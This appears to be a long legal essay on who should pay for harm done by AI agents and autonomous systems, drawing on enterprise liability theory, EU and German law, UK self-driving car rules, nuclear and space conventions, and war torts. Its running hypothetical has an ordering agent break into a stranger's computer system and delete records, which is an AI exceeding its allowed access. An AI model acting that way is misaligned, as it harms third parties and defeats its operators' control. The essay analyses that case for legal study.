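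The reply is logically sound, because characteristic risks are a narrower category than harms an enterprise could insure against, but it is harder to apply. Keating admits that courts struggle when several activities combine, as when a train hits a car at a level crossing and the railway, the driver, the carmaker and the traffic authority all contributed. He adds that judging reasonable care can be just as difficult. Rabin is less optimistic about the theory in practice. Spreading losses can conflict with encouraging safety, and he finds that courts retreated once the theory's full implications became clear.

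The break-in by the ordering agent probably falls inside the boundary. A firm that gives software access to a network and leaves it to overcome obstacles increases the risk that it will enter other people's systems. If the firm's van hit a cyclist on the way to collect a new server, the accident would have nothing to do with agents. It is less clear whether the break-in belongs to the developer's activity or the firm's. Keating looks past corporate form and treats refiners, hauliers and petrol stations as one enterprise because contracts tie their work together. A developer and its customers might count as one enterprise for the same reason. The victim could then claim against the whole enterprise, but this would not settle how the developer and the firm should divide the damages.

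Friendly's boundary may also move as agents become common. If nearly every business ran them, the risk of a break-in might start to look like an ordinary hazard of having a computer. Keating's treatment of driving suggests how victims could then be compensated. Where victims and injurers take part in the same activity and benefit about equally, he favours arrangements such as no-fault car insurance, which pays people regardless of blame but usually pays them less. A business that ran no agents would still have a stronger claim to full compensation.

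### Customers and the public also benefit

The firm's owners gain from its agents, but its customers may also gain from cheaper deliveries, and the public from a more productive economy. If everyone who benefits should pay, it seems arbitrary to make only the firm pay.

Customers do pay, through higher prices, although the law collects the money from the firm. Some victims are customers too, but a household that saves $4 a year on its water bill has not thereby agreed to a flooded basement. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) argues that customers who are victims still have a claim, because someone who suffers a serious injury bears far more than their share of the burden.

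The public's gain is harder to deal with. Keating gives the example of lorries that carry petrol through American cities and occasionally explode. Los Angeles residents, who drive a lot, gain more from them than Manhattan residents do, but even Manhattan residents gain something. He accepts that the fairest way to divide the costs in such cases is open to argument. The law has to decide how broadly to define the enterprise, and its definitions have varied. Workers' compensation charges a firm, the American scheme for miners with black lung disease charges an industry, and New Zealand compensates accident victims through a scheme for the whole society.

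The benefit test can place liability on parties other than the deployer. If a public health service used an AI system to find cancers early and everyone had an equal chance of needing it, paying for its errors from taxes would fit the principle that those who benefit should pay. Commercial ordering agents are different because their gains go mainly to the firm, its suppliers and its customers.

### Paying without being to blame

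Keating argues that strict liability does not condemn a careful firm's conduct, though the firm may feel that a $10 million bill punishes it for nothing. The firm was free to run its agents on condition that it paid for the damage. Keating also rejects Nagel's claim that strict liability is irrational as a moral position. He says people pay only for harm that their own activity has done, so strict liability does not hold them accountable for fate alone.

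More surprisingly, Keating argues that enterprise liability protects people from luck better than negligence does. He borrows Jeremy Waldron's example of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on without incident. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who sues for $5 million and bankrupts him. Negligence law treats the two drivers differently although they were equally careless. If everyone who creates a similar risk paid into a common fund, each would face a predictable premium. Keating thinks this would leave people freer to act and make victims more secure.

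This defence depends on the fund. If two firms were equally careful but only one had an agent that got into a stranger's computer, they would share the loss if both were insured. Without insurance, strict liability would ruin one and spare the other, as negligence law does with Fate and Fortune. A legislature that relied on Keating's argument would therefore have good reason to make insurance compulsory.

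Some legal theorists think that spreading losses in this way abandons the purpose of private law. Ernest Weinrib holds that a lawsuit should connect the person who did a harm with the person who suffered it. Arthur Ripstein asks why a scheme that plays down who caused which injury should help accident victims but not people who fall ill. Keating answers that people can justly resent harm that others do to them, whereas nobody is answerable for natural misfortune. He also thinks that modern accidents are more closely connected to activities than to individuals. Among a thousand similar lorries, one will eventually explode, and which one is largely a matter of chance.

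The British legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that people can owe compensation without being to blame, because they are responsible for the outcomes of their conduct. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), he compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit for successes that were partly due to chance, so they should accept the failures as well. He thought this fair as long as a person has the ordinary ability to succeed more often than they fail. If an agent found a cheap supplier that nobody had told it to look for, the firm would keep the savings, so it cannot easily say that the deletion had nothing to do with it.

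Honoré thought that responsibility for an outcome created a legal duty to pay only when combined with something more, such as fault or an activity that carried a special danger. His argument therefore shows why the firm has to answer for the deletion in some way. To conclude that it must also pay the $10 million, one would have to show that running unattended agents is especially dangerous, or add Keating's argument about sharing burdens.

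### What counts as profit

Judges and scholars often say that those who "profit" should pay, but they rarely mean accounting profit. The Coast Guard, for example, earned nothing from Lane's shore leave. The argument depends on whether an organisation runs an activity for its own purposes. Being able to spread the cost is a separate condition, and some organisations meet one much better than the other.

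| Organisation | What it gains | Who would share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI company that makes a loss | Revenue, customers and a stronger market position | Customers and investors |
| Charity | Progress towards its aims, and savings on staff | Donors and the people it helps |
| Publisher of free model weights | Perhaps reputation, recruits or sales of other services | Nobody who downloads the model, since it has no price |
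| Public agency | Help with its public duties | Taxpayers, or people who pay its charges |

Net profit would be a poor test for liability. OpenAI, for example, has large revenue but also makes large losses, so it would owe nothing if only profitable companies had to pay. Any company could also avoid liability by spending more on growth. Losses do matter to Keating's fourth step, however, because a company that sells below cost passes part of its accident bill to investors. If they stop funding it, it may be judgement-proof, meaning that it cannot pay victims the full damages.

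The charity in *Bazley* argued that non-profit organisations should be exempt from vicarious liability because they do work the community needs. The court refused because an exemption would leave the abused children to bear the harm arising from that work. On the same day, in *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, it decided by four votes to three that a non-profit children's club was not vicariously liable for an employee who had abused two children, mostly away from the club, because the link between the job and the abuse was weaker than in *Bazley*. The majority also noted that such clubs cannot recover the cost of liability by raising prices, as a business can. A charity that uses an AI agent to schedule food deliveries has the same difficulty, since it gains from the agent in the relevant sense but might have to pay a large award out of its food budget.

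A publisher of free model weights releases the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. If the logistics firm downloaded such a model, the firm would be running the agents and the benefit test would apply to it. A university that released the model for research might gain very little. A company that gave it away to attract customers for its paid services would gain more, but it still would not be doing the ordering. One could describe publication itself as an activity with characteristic risks, such as strangers removing the model's safeguards. But the publisher has no list of users and no price to raise, so Keating's reasoning supports strict liability for publishers only weakly. A claim that the publisher was careless to release the model would have a firmer basis.

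The theory fits public agencies well. In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a city could be liable for a police officer who raped a woman he had detained. It reasoned that the community gains from police powers and should bear the cost when officers abuse them. A public agency can also spread losses better than most firms, because it draws on a large group of taxpayers and seldom runs out of money. But governments often limit the claims people can bring against them.

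### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German case from 2026 appears to connect liability for AI with business activity. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, and *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that one summary falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. The court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the decision became widely known in June, when Google said it would appeal.

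A Munich court denied Google host privilege for its AI Overviews mainly for reasons other than the benefit test. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which taken alone sounds like that test. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the main reasons: the summaries use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) adds that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected its argument that users were responsible for checking the results themselves.

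Most of this concerns authorship, because the court had to decide whether Google was passing on other people's statements, which European law partly protects, or making its own. An editorial headnote to the judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2026), Bavaria's legal database, describes the summaries as the operator's own content, to which the protection does not apply. The reference to business activities helps show whose statements they were, but it is not an argument that Google should pay because it earns money from the summaries. The concern for victims without a remedy is closer to enterprise liability, but a court could share that concern regardless of who profits.

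Schneier's figures could support an argument from characteristic risk. Tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI summaries, and Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. From this he calculates that it produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That number is too high if many searches show no summary, and most of the mistakes harm nobody. Even so, at anything like that scale, some false accusations are predictable.

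The Munich court did not have to decide whether Google should pay for such accusations when it has taken reasonable care. German courts can order someone to stop making false statements without finding them at fault, but they normally award damages only for fault. If the publishers sued for lost business, the injunction would help them show that the statements were Google's. They would probably still have to prove that Google had been careless, a requirement that enterprise liability would remove.

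## Laws that look at both control and benefit

To make companies pay for harm caused by AI without proof of carelessness, a legislature would first have to define which company pays. Lawmakers and judges have faced the same problem with cars and pirated music, and they have looked at both who controls the activity and who gains from it. The European Parliament took this approach in its 2020 proposal for an AI liability law.

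### The keeper of a German car

When a car injures someone or damages property, German law makes the car's keeper, or *Halter*, pay compensation even if nobody drove carelessly. Section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* (English translation, juris 2021) imposes this duty, but the Act does not define the keeper. Magnus (2019), in *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany*, takes a definition from the case law of the Federal Court of Justice, under which the keeper is the person who generally uses the car in their own interest, benefits from its use, and can decide when it runs and who uses it. The keeper is usually, but not always, the owner. Lutzi (2026), in *Schema 2b StVG*, a teaching sheet for law students in Augsburg, gives a shorter definition, in which the keeper uses the car on their own account (benefit) and has actual power over it (control).

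The courts have given a different reason for each element. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice called keeper liability the price of being allowed to create a source of danger with a vehicle, according to Krizic's guide for law students. This is close to Keating's argument that a firm may run a risky activity on condition that it pays for the damage. The reason for the control element is clearest in Austria, which has a similar concept. The legal database Jusline records the Austrian Supreme Court's view that keepers are expected to take every care, which is fair only if they have power over the vehicle.

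A keeper has few defences. One is force majeure, such as a sudden lightning strike, but Magnus explains that a malfunction inside the car never counts as force majeure, even if nobody could have foreseen it. A keeper therefore cannot avoid paying by showing that self-driving software behaved unpredictably. The driver also has to pay, unless they prove they were not at fault.

The Act limits what a keeper owes without fault to €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €1 million for damage to property. Both limits double when the car was driving itself. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour are normally exempt from keeper liability, but autonomous ones, such as small delivery robots on the road, are not. A victim who has lost more than the limit can still sue for the rest under the general law, but must prove fault.

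### The operators in the European Parliament's proposal

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution that asked the European Commission for a new regulation and included a full draft. The Commission later chose a different approach, so the draft never became law. It would have made the "operators" of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, and it defined two kinds:

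- A frontend operator is a person or organisation that has some control over a risk arising from how the system runs, and that "benefits from its operation".
- A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and an essential support service, and therefore also has a degree of control over that risk.

In the ordering example, the logistics firm is a frontend operator. The developer is a backend operator if it keeps updating and supporting the model, although the draft would have left the developer to product liability law where that law already applied. Only the definition of a frontend operator mentions benefit.

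The draft defines control broadly, to include any action that influences how the system operates and so how much risk it creates for other people. The logistics firm meets this definition by choosing which accounts its agents can access, whether or not it could have stopped the deletion.

Parliament justified making operators liable on the ground that they control a risk, as car owners do, and added that victims would often find the operator first. It gave no reason for including benefit, which would not have affected how operators shared the cost either. A victim could have claimed the full amount from any operator, and the operators would then have divided it according to how much control each had over the risk. The benefit requirement seems to matter mainly because the idea of control is so broad. Without the benefit requirement, the night supervisor would count as a frontend operator,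 since pressing a stop button influences what the agents do.

Operators of high-risk systems could not have escaped liability by proving that they took care, or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. They would have needed insurance, and would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or other economic loss. These limits would have applied to each incident, so several victims of the same incident would have had to share the capped amount.

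For all other AI systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. An operator could rebut this by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. If a hacker interfered with the system and was untraceable or had no money, the operator still had to pay. By contrast, German law makes a car thief liable instead of the keeper. The keeper is liable as well only if their own carelessness made the theft possible.

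### Vicarious copyright liability and Cox v. Sony

American courts use a similar two-part test to decide when one party must pay for another's copyright infringement. A defendant is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it, whether or not it knows about the infringement.

The leading case is *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H.L. Green Co.* (1963). A chain of department stores let another company run record counters in its shops in return for a share of the revenue, and that company sold bootleg records. The federal appeals court in New York held the chain liable because it could supervise the counters and earned money from every sale. The court reasoned that liability would encourage the chain to police the counters.

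*Cox v. Sony* tested how direct the financial interest has to be. Cox, an American internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices over two years that its subscribers were pirating music, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the record companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who did not pay. A jury found Cox vicariously liable and also liable for contributory infringement, which concerns a defendant's own part in helping someone infringe. It awarded the record companies $1 billion.

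In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability for Cox. Subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music, so the court reasoned that Cox did not profit from the piracy itself. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, so it stands, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected contributory liability too. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability now requires intent, which a claimant can show only if the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement.

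Cox would meet the benefit test because it ran its network for its own advantage. Copyright law requires a gain from the wrong itself, which is much harder to prove. If courts applied that standard to AI agents, the logistics firm would owe nothing, because it gained nothing from the destruction of a stranger's records. The comparison is limited, though, because Cox's subscribers pirated music for their own purposes, whereas the agent was doing the firm's work.

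### When a party meets only one element

A party that has control without the required benefit is usually not liable under these rules, although it may still be liable for its own carelessness. Cox could disconnect its subscribers but was not vicariously liable. Someone who rents a car in Germany for a day decides where it goes but is not its keeper, because the rental company still gets the economic gain. A customer who crashes is liable as the driver only if they were at fault.

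Benefit without control is not enough either. The court in the department store case compared the chain with landlords. A landlord who charges a fixed rent, doesn't supervise the tenant and doesn't know of any piracy is not liable for what the tenant sells, even though the tenant may pay the rent from the proceeds. Under German law, a bank can own a car as security for a loan without being its keeper, because the borrower still drives it and pays for its upkeep.

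These results depend on the period over which one assesses control. A rental company does not control the customer's route, but it decided to hire out the car and will soon have it back. Under a long lease, the customer may pay the car's running costs and be free to use it whenever and wherever they like. Krizic reports that the Federal Court of Justice accepted in 1983 that such a customer can be the keeper, even though the leasing company owns the car and earns money from it. Swiss law also requires both elements, but according to guidance on the federal website regress.admin.ch (2013), the definition does not give a clear answer in every case.

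Firms can also avoid a law that requires both control and benefit by splitting them between parties. Suppose the logistics firm pays a small contractor at cost to run its agents, and the contractor alone sets their permissions. The firm gets most of the benefit, while the contractor has the control but cannot pay $10 million. German courts reduce this problem by looking at an arrangement's economic reality instead of its legal form. Parliament's draft reduced it by defining control so broadly that the firm would probably still have it, since it chose the contractor's task and could end the arrangement. If no party had both control and benefit, the business that lost its records would have to prove that someone was careless.

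### The manufacturer's control in EU product liability law

A law can also name one liable party and use control or benefit only to set the limits of its liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026.

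The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (September 2024 text) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, including for their own use, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. The preamble adds that the law should treat a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, and it gives the "fair apportionment of risk" in modern technology as the reason for liability without fault.

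The directive uses control to decide how long a manufacturer remains responsible. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it supplies none. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can always update it, so the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model was safe at launch.

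The benefit element is weaker, because a manufacturer can be liable without making a profit or even charging for the product, provided it supplies the product in the course of a commercial activity. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside such an activity. A university that released a model purely for research would probably be exempt, while a company that gave one away to attract customers for its paid services might not be.

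Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of the technology. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, so some breaches of the AI Act's design duties could matter in a claim.

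The directive compensates only people, not companies, and it excludes data that the victim used even partly for professional purposes. If a defect in the model had caused the ordering agent to wipe a family's photographs, the family could claim the restoration costs from the developer, but the business that lost $10 million worth of records could claim nothing under the directive.

### What was lost with the AI Liability Directive

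The business might have had an easier claim under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 alongside the new product liability rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and formally withdrew it later that year.

The proposal differed greatly from the strict regime that Parliament had requested. Claimants would still have had to show that a developer or deployer was at fault under national law, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had proved a relevant fault, a court could in many cases have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output. The rules would have applied to claims by companies as well as individuals.

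The second kind of help would have mattered most in the ordering example. Even if the business persuades a court that the firm was careless to let one person watch forty agents, it must still show that better supervision would have prevented the deletion. That may be impossible if the agent acted within seconds and left an incomplete log. The presumption would have required the firm to prove that its poor supervision did not cause the deletion. Some national courts may ease the burden of proof on their own, but claimants can no longer expect the same help across the EU.

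Axel Voss, the German conservative who was guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal, and consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission for new liability rules. Some supporters of legislation want a different text. In a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued for holding a single operator of a high-risk system strictly liable, which is closer to the 2020 draft. This would help victims more than the withdrawn directive because they would not have to prove fault.

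### Britain's authorised companies

Britain has gone further than the EU in deciding beforehand which company is responsible for an autonomous system, although so far only for vehicles. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires every approved self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this company submits the vehicle for approval and may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership of the two. If the vehicle breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw its approval.

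The control element is the company's duty to keep the vehicle safe. The definition has no benefit element, but the company has to be of good repute and good financial standing. The financial requirement addresses the danger of a judgement-proof company more directly than a benefit test would, because a start-up can gain a lot from its cars and still be unable to pay for a serious crash.

Some approved vehicles will still have a person at the wheel, whom the UK Parliament calls the user-in-charge. This person can take control, but while the car is driving itself, they commit no offence if it drives dangerously. They lose this immunity if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so in time. The car must give them enough time to prepare, and must respond safely if they do not take over. An alert a fifth of a second before impact, like the one in Tempe, would not satisfy these rules.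 The Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommended the scheme in 2022, reasoned that a person who is not driving should not be prosecuted for how the car drives.

For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, who must be of good financial standing and have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act therefore separates two kinds of control that other laws tend to combine. One company answers for the vehicle's ability to drive, and a licensed operator, which could be the same company, answers for overseeing its journeys.

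CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a separate, earlier law, from 2018, governs compensation for an injured cyclist. The self-driving car's insurer pays first, without the victim having to prove fault, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. The government can also order regulated companies that break the 2024 Act's rules to compensate people.

Britain has not yet put the new roles into practice. The government cannot approve any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the principles were still a draft when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) in September. Carrilho (2026) reports that the government aims for full implementation in 2027.

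### Nuclear plant operators

Nuclear law goes furthest in placing liability on one party. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else. Lawyers call this "channelling" liability. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the operator still pays, and it can recover the money from the supplier only in narrow cases, such as when their contract expressly allows it. The new EU product liability directive does not apply to nuclear accidents covered by these conventions.

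The conventions define the operator as whoever the state designates or recognises as the operator of the plant. That company normally runs the plant and sells its electricity, so it would usually meet both the control test and the benefit test, but a court does not have to apply either. The governments that drafted the Paris Convention had practical reasons for making one company liable. Victims would not have to work out which of many companies caused an accident, and insurers could put their limited funds into one policy for each plant instead of also insuring every supplier.

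Nuclear operators have to carry insurance or other financial security. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, sets their liability at a minimum of €700 million per accident, and governments provide further money. Japanese law made TEPCO solely liable for the 2011 Fukushima disaster and required it to hold cover of 120 billion yen for the site, but compensation ran to trillions of yen and the state had to support the company. Channelling liability to the operator makes clear who must pay, but a large accident can still exhaust the operator's funds.

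### Who would pay for the ordering agent's damage

None of these laws was written for an agent that gets into a stranger's computer, so the table applies most of them by analogy. The table covers a case in which the loss is $10 million and the logistics firm uses the developer's model every night.

| Rule | Who would pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 draft, if ordering agents were on the high-risk list | The logistics firm, perhaps with the developer | €1 million |
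| Parliament's 2020 draft, if they were not | The logistics firm, unless it proved that it took the required care | National law sets the amount |
| German keeper liability | The logistics firm | €2 million, unless the business proves fault |
| American vicarious copyright liability | Probably nobody | Neither the firm nor the developer gained directly from the deletion |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody | The victim is a company and the records are professional data |
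| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | The firm or the developer, if the business proved fault | Help with proof, but no strict liability |
| British rules for self-driving cars | The logistics firm's insurer, which could then pursue the developer | A statutory limit on property damage |
| Nuclear channelling | The logistics firm, through its insurer | The amount set by law, even if the developer was at fault |

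The rules that combine control and benefit would mostly hold the logistics firm liable, except in copyright, where the gain has to come from the infringement itself. None of them would make the night supervisor pay without fault. But limits on compensation can matter as much as who is liable. Under Parliament's draft, the supposedly stricter rules for high-risk systems could leave the victim of a large loss worse off. If the agents were on the high-risk list, the harmed business would recover little more than a tenth of its loss. If they were not, it might recover everything, because a firm whose supervisor can check only 5% of the agents' actions would struggle to prove that it had monitored them.

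The German rental cases suggest when the developer might have to pay instead. The logistics firm resembles a customer with a long lease, since it runs the agents every night and decides what they do. If it had hired one agent for a single job, the developer would be more like a car rental company, which remains the keeper while a customer drives. By that reasoning, a developer that sells agents' work by the task could be running them for its own advantage, even though its customers choose the tasks.

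## Making states and arms suppliers pay for harm by autonomous weapons

A car's keeper or a nuclear plant's operator has to pay even for an accident that nobody foresaw, but armies mostly do not. In the invented case of the artillery commander whose loitering munition mistook a farm lorry for a radar truck, probably nobody is criminally liable, and the families of the three dead farm workers may have no right to compensation either. In *War Torts*, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed to change this by extending tort law to armed conflict. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim compensation. A war tort would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state has to pay, whether or not any individual deserves punishment.

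### The case for strict state liability

Crootof's 2016 argument has six steps:

1. A war crime requires someone to have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly.
2. Autonomous weapons will sooner or later commit serious violations without anyone acting wilfully.
3. Courts cannot convict anyone in those cases, and should not, because nobody is morally guilty.
4. The weapons are too useful for states to give up, so an effective ban is unlikely.
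5. States already owe reparation for violations by their forces, and should owe it for violations by the weapons they field.
6. Victims could hardly ever prove who had been careless, so this liability should be strict.

The second step relies on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will inevitably have accidents, given enough time. Crootof imagines a torpedo-carrying weapon that patrols the sea for enemy warships but sinks a cruise ship. The cause might be a software bug, a situation that nobody tested, or an enemy's deception.

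Making carelessness a war crime would avoid the third step. Crootof objects that deadly accidents are so common in war that this would make every commander a criminal, and prosecutors would then choose cases for political reasons or bring none. She and Marta Bo, who expects criminal law to adapt, disagree less than they seem to. Bo proposes asking whether the accused knew of the risk to civilians, which is mostly a test of recklessness, and Crootof also wants courts to punish recklessness. War torts are meant for accidents in which nobody was reckless.

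The sixth step resembles enterprise liability. Crootof describes the state as a stand-in for everyone who designs, makes, programs and deploys the weapon, so a victim would not have to work out which of them made the mistake. The state could reduce what it owed only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

Limiting strict liability to violations is a weakness, because the laws of war excuse honest and reasonable mistakes. Some of the accidents that worry Crootof may therefore not be violations, and this liability would not help the farm workers' families if the attack was lawful.

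### What states already owe

The existing law of state responsibility has the same limit. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules of this law in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat them as a guide to customary international law. A state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches an international obligation, and it must then make full reparation by restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or, where neither is enough, acknowledging the wrong.

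Suppose the farm workers were citizens of the enemy state. If the commander's unit had ignored a report that this model confuses lorries with radar trucks, it probably failed to take the precautions that the laws of war require, and the commander's state would owe reparation. If there was no such report and the check of the area was adequate, there was probably no breach, and the state would owe nothing. Reisman gives a simpler example in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*. A platoon fighting abroad paralyses a local woman who happened to live where the two sides fought. If the soldiers obeyed the laws of war, their state does not have to provide a remedy.

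The same is true even of harm an army expects. If the army attacks a barracks knowing that the blast will kill people next door, its state owes their families nothing unless the expected harm was excessive.

Even when a state has to pay for breaching international law, the money goes to another state. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm to people, property and natural resources during its military intervention there. Congolese victims had no right to sue Uganda before the court or to receive a share directly. States also often give up their citizens' claims in peace treaties, and state immunity generally prevents victims from suing a foreign army in their own courts.

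There may be an exception for aggressors. According to Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability*, the legal scholar Adil Haque interprets the Uganda judgment to mean that a state that starts an unlawful war is liable for all the damage it directly causes in combat, even through attacks that were lawful in themselves. Abraham thinks the judgment clearly supports this only for occupied territory.

Armies also make voluntary payments. Crootof reports that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. The US Foreign Claims Act allows claims for damage by American forces abroad, but it has a "combat exclusion", which Smart examines in *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*. A villager whose wall is knocked down by an army lorry on a supply run may therefore have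 a better claim than one whose house is destroyed by a shell. Payments for combat damage depend on policy. The American military made none in 2020 or 2022 and only one in 2021, although Congress had authorised money for them.

### From autonomous weapons to all civilian harm

A second article with the main title *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) drops the requirement of a violation. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. This fixes the weak point in the earlier argument. It also stops compensation from depending on the type of weapon, since a family whose house collapses loses the same amount whether an autonomous weapon or a pilot selected the target.

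The wider proposal is less definite about the standard of liability. In 2016 Crootof insisted on strict liability for autonomous weapons. Abraham reports that the 2022 article leaves open whether states should pay for all harm or only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) treats this as one of many choices for whoever designs the system, along with who may claim and what they must prove. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a piece for Lawfare, sketches one possible design, which borrows from the American fund for victims of the September 11 attacks. Claimants could either take a quick and fairly certain payment from a commission or bring a slower case against a particular state and perhaps learn what had happened.

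*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) starts from workers' compensation, as enterprise liability did. Since the Second World War, American law has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for death or injury from the hazards of war. If a shell injures an American contractor and the villager standing beside him, only the contractor can count on payment. The paper proposes that states offer similar compensation to any civilian their military operations harm.

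### Satellites that fall to earth

States have accepted strict liability for one dangerous technology with military uses. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. It is therefore liable even when a private company owns the satellite and earns the revenue, although it can use national law to require the company to carry insurance or repay it.

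If one satellite hits another in orbit, liability depends on fault. The difference from the rule for damage on the ground fits Keating's fairness argument. Satellite operators expose each other to similar risks and gain from the same activity, while a farmer under the flight path has not agreed to any such exchange. A comparable rule for war would distinguish soldiers, who may lawfully attack each other, from civilians.

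In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, without formally accepting liability. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, but it recovered only about half of its claim. The convention allows either side to ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

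States might hesitate to accept a similar rule for weapons, which do damage every day of a war, most of it intended, whereas a falling satellite is a rare accident and its owner is usually easy to identify. The 1972 treaty also covers only harm to foreigners, so a similar rule would not help the farm workers if the commander had been defending his own country and they were his fellow citizens.

### Who benefits from a weapon

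The benefit test can apply to armies even though they don't earn a profit, because a state uses a weapon for its own purposes and gains military advantages from autonomy. Fewer of its soldiers are in danger, one person can supervise several weapons, and a machine can react faster than a crew. Crootof observes that weapons which reduce the risk to troops leave civilians with more of the burden. Keating's argument would therefore favour compensating the farm workers' families.

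Benefit is a poorer guide to who should pay when a state has not chosen to fight. A country that resists an invasion gains its survival, but few people would call that a profit, and the invader created the need for the weapons. Smart argues for compensating all civilian victims without proof of negligence, particularly when a powerful state attacks a much weaker one that did not start the conflict. The benefit test is most persuasive in that case. In a defensive war, it would make more sense for the aggressor to pay in the end, even if the defender compensated the victims first.

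The manufacturer earns revenue from the weapon but does not usually operate it, so it resembles a developer that licenses an ordering agent. A supplier that hosts the targeting software and updates it throughout the war is closer to operating the weapon. In the United States, however, both kinds of supplier have strong protection against claims.

The main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

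- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court sent the case back to the appeals court to check whether the supplier met these conditions. It reasoned that military design involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choices. It also expected suppliers to pass the cost of damages on to the government through higher prices. The court treated this expected price increase as a reason to bar such claims, whereas under enterprise liability it is a reason to allow them. The argument about design trade-offs is stronger, but it is a better argument for protecting the design decision than for leaving the victim unpaid.

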